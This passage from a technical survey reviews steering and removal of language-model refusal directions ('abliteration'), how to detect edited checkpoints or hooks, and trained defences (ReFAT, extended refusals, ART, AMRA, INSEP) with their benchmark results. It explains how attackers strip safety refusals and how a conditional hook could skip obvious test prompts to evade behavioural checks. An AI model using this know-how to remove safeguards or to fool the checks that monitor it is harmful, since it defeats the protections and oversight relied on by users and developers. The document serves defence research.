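h' = h         otherwise
```

The threshold θ sets how closely an activation must match the category, and α sets the strength of the steering. For example, let c = (1, 0), θ = 0.8 and αv = (3, 4). The activation (2, 1) has a similarity of 2/√5 ≈ 0.89, so CAST changes it to (5, 5). The activation (1, 2) has a similarity of 0.45, so CAST leaves it unchanged. For some layers the comparison is reversed, and in practice CAST first applies a nonlinear function to the projection. The test and the steering can take place at different layers. Once the condition is met, CAST adds the vector in every later forward pass of that reply.

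The calculation takes about as little compute as a projection, but an ordinary Python `if` would have to copy s to the CPU and wait for it. ORIGAMI instead stores the result of the test on the GPU, where the steering kernels at later layers read it.

CAST works only as well as its test for when to steer. *C-ΔΘ* (Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) compares it with steering that is always on and with the paper's own edited weights. For prompts about crime, the table shows the percentage of harmful prompts refused, followed by the percentage of harmless ones refused.

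| Method | Llama-3.1 8B | Llama-3.2 1B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 42.2 / 1.2 | 44.4 / 1.4 | 34.8 / 1.4 |
| Steering always on | 84.6 / 25.0 | 65.4 / 48.6 | 90.2 / 68.0 |
| CAST | 81.8 / 1.8 | 65.4 / 48.6 | 78.4 / 19.4 |
| Edited weights | 83.6 / 2.6 | 84.6 / 6.6 | 90.8 / 2.8 |

On Llama-3.1 8B, CAST kept nearly all the benefit of steering and refused few harmless prompts. On Llama-3.2 1B, it gave the same results as constant steering, as if every prompt had met the condition.

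*AlphaSteer* (2025) reports that CAST scored 0% on two sets of mathematics problems because most of the problems fell on the harmful side of the threshold and the models refused to answer them. When *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) used CAST to reduce toxic text, the condition often failed to trigger, especially in Gemma 2 2B.

The edited weights in the table show that a model can refuse selectively without a test at inference. Kasliwal and colleagues trained one copy of each model to refuse harmful prompts and another to comply, changing under 5% of the weights, and added a multiple of the difference between the copies to the original. Across six models and five topics, the edited models refused between 14.2% and 92.8% of harmful prompts, with the lowest rate on health questions. The edit also has to be trained in advance, whereas an operator can change CAST's threshold at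 any time.

### Serving an edited checkpoint

An edited checkpoint, the saved file of a model's modified weights, needs no plug-in, and a server can compile it and record its graphs as usual. All requests use the same weights, so they can also share cached computation when their prompts begin the same way.

Weight edits take more storage than hooks and make it slower to switch back to the original model. In a 16-bit format, a second copy of an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 16 GB, while a direction of 4,096 numbers takes 8 KB. Returning to the original weights normally means reloading them. Blum and colleagues measured restart times for vLLM of 28 seconds with Llama-3.1-8B and 60 seconds with larger models such as Qwen3-32B. Recording CUDA graphs took about 70% of that time. During a restart, the server answers no requests, and requests in progress lose their KV caches.

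Weight orthogonalization can be stored more compactly, because it subtracts r̂ times the single row r̂ᵀW from each writer matrix W. Storing r̂ and these rows takes about 1.4 MB for Llama-3.1-8B, and adding r̂(r̂ᵀW) back to the edited matrix W' restores W apart from rounding. The change to each matrix is also a rank-1 LoRA update, the smallest possible. Servers such as Punica and S-LoRA keep one base model in memory and can apply a different LoRA update to each request. In principle, such a server could apply the weight edit to only some requests, if it supports updates to every writer matrix, including the embedding. Those requests would then require extra arithmetic, as they do with a hook.

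| | Python forward hook | Edit inside the CUDA graph | Edited checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latency | Often more than doubles the time per token if the server loses its graphs | At most 8% more time per token in ORIGAMI's tests of four methods | No added operations |
| Storage | The direction and a few lines of code | The direction, a plug-in and some GPU memory | A second copy of the model, or a small file of differences |
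| Reversibility | Immediate in eager mode, but compiled code may keep the edit | Microseconds in ORIGAMI | A reload, typically with a restart |
| Per-request control | Yes, if the code tracks each request's rows | Yes | No, unless the server applies the edit as a LoRA update |
| Conditional use | Any rule that Python can express | Rules that GPU kernels can compute | No separate switch, though trained edits can be selective |
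| Portability | PyTorch models with the expected modules | Supported models on one serving engine | Any software that runs the original model |

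## Evaluations of security and defences

### Who can make each change

Whether someone can use a hook or a weight edit depends on what they have access to. Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can do both. An ordinary user of a hosted model can do neither, because the user only exchanges text with a server that somebody else runs. The operator of that server can add a hook to the serving code without touching the model file. (Some servers also let users change steering settings for their own requests, which gives those users part of the operator's control.)

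Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) write in *INSEP* that a company hosting a model can protect it by filtering inputs, limiting how fast users send requests, monitoring use and withdrawing access, while someone with open weights can work on them offline for as long as they like.

Users of a hosted model cannot edit its activations directly, but they can attack it through prompts, and many of these attacks seem to weaken the refusal direction. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, studied four kinds of prompt attack on three models. Successful attacks moved activations roughly opposite to the refusal direction. When they held the component along that direction at its average for unmodified harmful requests, the attacks succeeded far less often. A defence against ablation might therefore also protect hosted models from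 prompt attacks.

### Checking the file and the running model

An edited checkpoint keeps its edit when loaded, and anyone can redistribute it. Someone who downloads a copy may not know it differs from the original. If the developer has published the original's cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from every byte of a file, the user can detect the difference by comparing hashes. But quantizing a model or converting it to another file format also changes the hash, so a mismatch does not prove that someone removed a safeguard.

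Someone who has the original weights can subtract the two versions. Complete weight orthogonalization leaves a distinctive pattern, which the earlier toy matrix shows:

```
W − W' = [[1.32, 0.48],
          [1.76, 0.64]]
```

Both columns are multiples of r̂ = (0.6, 0.8). In a full model, the differences for all the writer matrices would point along one shared direction, whereas ordinary fine-tuning would normally change the matrices in many directions. The edit also leaves a trace that can be found without the original model. Since r̂ᵀW' = 0 for every writer matrix, there is a direction along which none of them can write, apart from rounding. A partial edit or later fine-tuning would weaken both patterns, so their absence does not show that a model is unedited.

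A hook passes all these checks because it leaves the weight file unchanged. The defender therefore also has to inspect the running code, including plug-ins and start-up scripts. Listing the registered hooks is not enough, since an operator can write the same projection into a module's `forward()` method or build it into a CUDA graph, and compiled code may keep applying a hook after its removal.

Behavioural tests can catch an edit whether it is in the weights or in a forward hook. The defender sends the same prompts to the server and to a trusted copy of the model, then compares the token scores, allowing for rounding. This is harder if the server returns only text, because the defender then has to compare refusal rates over many prompts. The prompts also have to resemble real requests, because a conditional hook could be set to skip obvious test prompts. A test with only harmless prompts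 might miss a change that mainly affects refusals.

### Training with the direction removed

Checks like these can reveal a modified model, but they can't stop someone from modifying a copy on their own computer. Researchers have therefore tried to train models that still refuse after an attacker removes the refusal direction. The developer has to apply such a defence before releasing the weights because, as Truong (2026) points out in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, an attacker who already has the undefended weights can use those instead. Most tests of these defences use models whose original weights are public, so the tests measure whether a method works but don't protect those models.

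Yu and colleagues' method, ReFAT, fine-tunes a model to refuse harmful requests while a projection ablates the refusal direction from its activations. The model has to learn to recognise harm from the remaining information. The direction changes as the weights do, so the training program recomputes it every four steps from a new sample of prompts. The program applies the ablation to only some of the harmful examples, and trains on harmless requests without it to preserve ordinary answers. After training, the model runs without the ablation.

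The table shows how often three models gave harmful answers under ablation. The middle column is for models fine-tuned on the same refusals without ablation during training.

| Model | Undefended | Ordinary refusal training | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 53.3% | 50.8% | 10.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.6% | 70.0% | 21.1% |
| Gemma 7B | 92.8% | 44.2% | 18.8% |

More refusal examples helped Gemma considerably but Llama hardly at all, so most of ReFAT's effect on Llama came from the ablation during training. Under attack, the defended Llama sometimes began its response in the friendly tone typical of compliance, but then refused.

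MMLU scores changed little, falling by 0.7 points on Llama and Mistral and rising by 0.4 on Gemma. Mistral answered somewhat fewer harmless but risky-sounding prompts, 88.4% compared with 92.4% before. Training took about 50% more forward passes than ordinary fine-tuning. Some prompt attacks still worked, often by moving the conversation into a style or language unlike that of the harmless instructions used to compute the direction.

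### Longer refusals

In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) propose a defence based on longer refusals. ("Abliteration" is a popular name for removing the refusal direction from a model's weights.) They hypothesise that short, formulaic refusals concentrate the refusal signal in one direction, where an attacker can easily find it. They therefore trained models to give a neutral overview of the topic, then an explicit refusal, then an ethical reason for it. The training set contained 4,289 harmful prompts, paired with extended refusals written by GPT-4o, and 5,711 ordinary instructions with answers.

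| Model | Refusals after the edit, undefended | Refusals after the edit, defended | MMLU cost before any attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 20.7% | 92.7% | 1.1 points |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 15.1% | 90.9% | 0.6 points |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 13.6% | 96.7% | 1.3 points |

These results are strong, especially because the attacker recomputed the direction on each defended model. Abu Shairah and colleagues tried many candidate directions and reported the one that lowered refusals most while leaving at least 70% of replies coherent.

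The refusal score could count incoherent replies as refusals, because it comes from a judge that labels replies safe or unsafe. Only 89.1% of the defended Llama's replies were coherent after the edit, whereas the undefended models stayed fully coherent. The attack also damaged the defended models' general abilities more. Llama's MMLU score fell from 46.4 to 41.8 with the defence, compared with a fall from 47.5 to 46.8 without it. That damage may discourage an attacker who wants a useful model.

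### Training against an edited copy

Some developers have designed safeguards against attackers who fine-tune a model to comply, but these evidently do not make the model's refusals hard to remove with a weight edit. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested two such safeguards in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*. On one set of harmful prompts, a weight edit raised the attack success rate of a protected Llama-3.1 8B from 2% to 73% with one safeguard and from 5% to 26% with the other.

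Their own defence, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), simulates the attack during training. At each step, the program computes refusal directions from the current weights and makes a temporary copy of the model with one layer edited, choosing the layer where the edit does the most damage. It calculates how the copy's weights would have to change to make harmful answers less likely, then applies that change to the original weights. A second training term keeps the original model refusing.

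On Gemma3-1B-IT, ART lowered the attack success rate from 93% to 49% but raised the share of harmless instructions that the model refused from 0% to 11%. On Llama-3.1 8B, the attack success rate fell from 99% to 65%, while the rate for fine-tuning attacks stayed at about 77%. Combining ART with the better of the two fine-tuning safeguards gave success rates of 67% for the weight edit and 43% for fine-tuning. No combination lowered the success rate to its level without an attack.

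These rates probably overstate how often a single edited checkpoint would comply. Kuo and colleagues count an attack on a prompt as successful if any of a set of differently edited models complies, and they used 96 edits for the 8-billion-parameter model. Someone sharing a checkpoint has to choose one edit. For the more vulnerable fine-tuning safeguard, the success rate was 73% with all 96 edits and 58% with a single edit chosen on separate prompts. For the stronger safeguard, the corresponding rates were 26% and 6%.

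### Moving the signal elsewhere

Truong's method, AMRA, makes the refusal direction harder to find without retraining the model. It changes the writer matrices so that they encode the refusal signal along a random direction, called an alias, at a much lower strength. For a single direction r̂ and an alias a, an output y becomes

```
y' = y − r̂(r̂ᵀy) + a(r̂ᵀy)
```

The first two terms are the same projection that an attacker would use. The third term preserves the information that the projection removes. With y = (1, 2), r̂ = (0.6, 0.8) and a = (0.02, −0.01), the component along r̂ is 2.2, so y' = (−0.32, 0.24) + 2.2·(0.02, −0.01) = (−0.276, 0.218). The component along r̂ is now only 0.0088, but the number 2.2 still sets the size of the alias term. AMRA also adjusts the matrices that read from the residual stream so that they respond to the new signal approximately as they did to the old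 one. (The real method finds r̂ by analysing how outputs differ between harmful and harmless prompts, and can replace several directions at once.)

Truong recomputed the refusal direction on the defended models and orthogonalized their weights against it. The refusal scores after the attack were:

| Model | Undefended, after the edit | AMRA, after the edit | Gain | AMRA, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
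| Llama-3 8B | 5.69 | 7.85 | 2.16 | 10.24 |
| Gemma-2 9B | −16.01 | −1.31 | 14.70 | 7.20 |

The scores can be negative, so these gains are not percentage points. Gemma's gain is much larger, but its score after the attack is still well below its score without one. Truong also reports that 1% of answers were harmful with AMRA, compared with only 2% for the undefended models. That low baseline suggests the measurement came before the attack, so it does not show how often an attacked model complies.

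The loss of utility also differed between Llama and Gemma. Llama's score on the GSM8K school mathematics problems fell from 70.2% to 68.8%, and its MMLU score fell by less than half a point. Gemma's GSM8K score fell from 56.2% to 33.6%. Truong attributes Gemma's larger drop to replacing four directions instead of one, which disturbed more of the residual stream.

### Making the averages overlap

Brugere and colleagues, who work at J.P. Morgan, try to make the difference between the average harmful and harmless activations uninformative, so that an attacker cannot use it to find the refusal direction. Their method, INSEP, measures how well the two groups separate along r̂:

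```
separability = (harmful average − harmless average)² / (harmful variance + harmless variance)
```

In the earlier toy example, the averages along r̂ were 6.4 and 1.4. If both variances are 1, separability is 5²/2 = 12.5. Dividing every activation by 10 would shrink the gap to 0.5 and each variance to 0.01, so separability would still be 12.5. Scaling down all the activations therefore doesn't lower separability, but making the harmful and harmless activations overlap more does.

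During training, INSEP repeatedly selects the prompts whose activations are easiest to separate and adjusts a small set of added weights to reduce the separation. Other loss terms train the model to repeat its original refusals and its original answers to harmless prompts. Without them, the easiest way to reduce the separation might be to make the model unable to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

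On Llama-3.2 1B, the mean-difference direction ranked harmful activations above harmless ones 99.7% of the time before the defence training and 48.8% of the time afterwards, about the same as guessing. Another linear direction could still separate the two groups almost perfectly, so the activations still contained information about harm. When Brugere and colleagues removed that other direction from the defended model, the average harm score was 0.036 on StrongREJECT's scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.395 for the same kind of edit to the undefended model.

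This result helps to reconcile INSEP with extended refusal. Abu Shairah and colleagues found that the weight edit brought the averages for harmful and harmless prompts closer together in every model, but much less so in their defended models, and they credit this for the continued refusals. INSEP, by contrast, pushes the averages together. Both defences could work, because a model can still distinguish harmful from harmless requests without relying on the difference between the averages.

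Brugere and colleagues also ran a larger comparison, with seven defences, eight models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, and five attacks. Four attacks edited the weights and one supplied the beginning of the model's reply. Since broken models also produce little harmful content, the comparison combined several measures:

```
score = (1 − harm) × min(coherence, directness, 1 − over-refusal)
        × min(1, MMLU / original MMLU)
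```

Directness is the share of replies that address the question, and over-refusal is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. The averages over the models were:

| Defence | Harm (lower is better) | Combined score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.499 | 0.469 |
| ReFAT | 0.586 | 0.391 |
| ART | 0.352 | 0.556 |
| AMRA (seven models) | 0.162 | 0.378 |
| INSEP | 0.083 | 0.799 |

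AMRA's results show why the quality measures matter. On Qwen2.5 7B, its average harm was slightly below INSEP's, but only 52.7% of its replies addressed the question. Its MMLU score fell from 78.2% to 66.3%, while INSEP left the score almost unchanged. AMRA's combined score was about 0.42, compared with 0.86 for INSEP.

ReFAT's result is surprising because Yu and colleagues found large improvements, while Brugere and colleagues found more harm than with no defence. They used different judges and mostly different models, and Brugere and colleagues trained their own versions of every defence at its published settings. The attacks also differed. Yu and colleagues used a separate direction at each layer and set its component to the harmless average. This differs from a weight edit that removes one direction everywhere, so robustness to one need not imply robustness to the other. The results do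 not show which of these differences matters most.

INSEP's developers ran the comparison themselves, after choosing its design and training data through extensive tests. They also tuned five of the competing methods, trying 100 settings for each on Qwen2.5 7B, and INSEP still performed better. They released no defended checkpoints, so other researchers would have to train their own to check the results.

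### What the attackers could change

A defence can look strong because the attacker in the test keeps using a method that the defence was built to stop. An adaptive evaluation lets the attacker respond to the defence, at least by recomputing the direction on the defended model. The five defences faced quite different tests in their original papers:

| Defence | Operation tested | How the attacker adapted |
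|---|---|---|
| ReFAT | Ablation during inference | Used the kind of ablation that the training simulated |
| Extended refusal | Weight edit | Recomputed the direction and kept the most damaging coherent edit |
| ART | Weight edit to one layer at a time | Searched over layers and strengths |
| AMRA | Weight edit | Recomputed the direction |
| INSEP | Four kinds of weight edit, plus a supplied opening | Recomputed the directions and searched over settings |

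None of the papers tested its defence against both a hook and the matching weight edit. When the edit is complete, the equivalence proof shows that a complete hook with the same direction would give the same outputs, so a result against one also applies to the other. The proof does not cover hooks that no weight edit can reproduce. Brugere and colleagues mention one such attack, which suppresses refusal through sparse autoencoder features during inference and produces no edited checkpoint to share. They did not include it in their comparison, so good results against weight edits may not hold against an operator who can run arbitrary code.

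Attackers can find weaknesses by searching more of the network for the same kind of direction. When attackers on Llama-3.2 1B could estimate the direction from more token positions, INSEP's worst-case harm was 0.328, compared with 0.795 for the undefended model. Training INSEP against this wider search lowered its worst case to 0.133. The developer can do this training only before release, but an attacker can try new methods on the released weights for years.

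The prompts that attackers used to estimate the direction also overlapped heavily with the prompts used to train INSEP. In a smaller test with separate prompts, harm was 0.033, compared with 0.489 for the undefended model, so the overlap does not seem to explain the protection. Brugere and colleagues did not test an attacker who optimizes a new direction against the defended model. This omission is important because Wollschläger and colleagues had already found refusal directions by optimization in 2025. Brugere and colleagues claim only to make attacks based on estimating the direction harder.

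An attacker who fine-tunes the model largely avoids having to find a refusal direction. After 100 steps of harmful fine-tuning on Llama-3.2 1B, the undefended model had a harm score of 0.727, and all seven defended versions scored between 0.705 and 0.790. INSEP's highest harm score under the weight edits and the supplied opening was 0.146, but after fine-tuning it scored 0.717, so its protection had almost disappeared.

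Reasoning may offer some unintended protection against ablation. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that ablation worked less reliably on reasoning models. Of their four models, only GPT-OSS-20B had documented training to reason about safety policies, so such training alone cannot explain the result.

### Whether to publish

Arditi and colleagues published the weight edit with their code, and it is debatable whether this made open models more dangerous. Publication may have added little danger, because several earlier studies they cite had already used fine-tuning to remove safety training from open models. The results above suggest that fine-tuning still works even where defences stop a weight edit. Users of either method can also share the resulting checkpoint, so the people who download it need no special skill.

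The concern is that the edit lowers the cost and skill needed to make that checkpoint. Arditi and colleagues describe the edit as simpler than fine-tuning because it needs no gradient-based training or examples of harmful answers. Kuo and colleagues expect attackers to try such methods before fine-tuning, and Brugere and colleagues note that public software now automates the edit. More people can therefore modify more models, including obscure ones that skilled attackers would have ignored.

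Fine-tuning could already remove a model's refusals, but the simpler edit probably affects how many modified models appear and how soon after a release. None of these papers measures that effect or any harm resulting from it. Publication also helped defenders. Developers of fine-tuning safeguards could learn that their methods left another way to remove refusals, and all five defences above build on the published account of the refusal direction.

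Publishing the weaknesses of defences involves a similar trade-off. Brugere and colleagues acknowledge that showing which defences fail on which models could help an attacker choose a target. They decided to publish because developers would otherwise keep relying on defences that failed in the tests. They also argue that they measured an existing threat, because all the attacks they used were already public.
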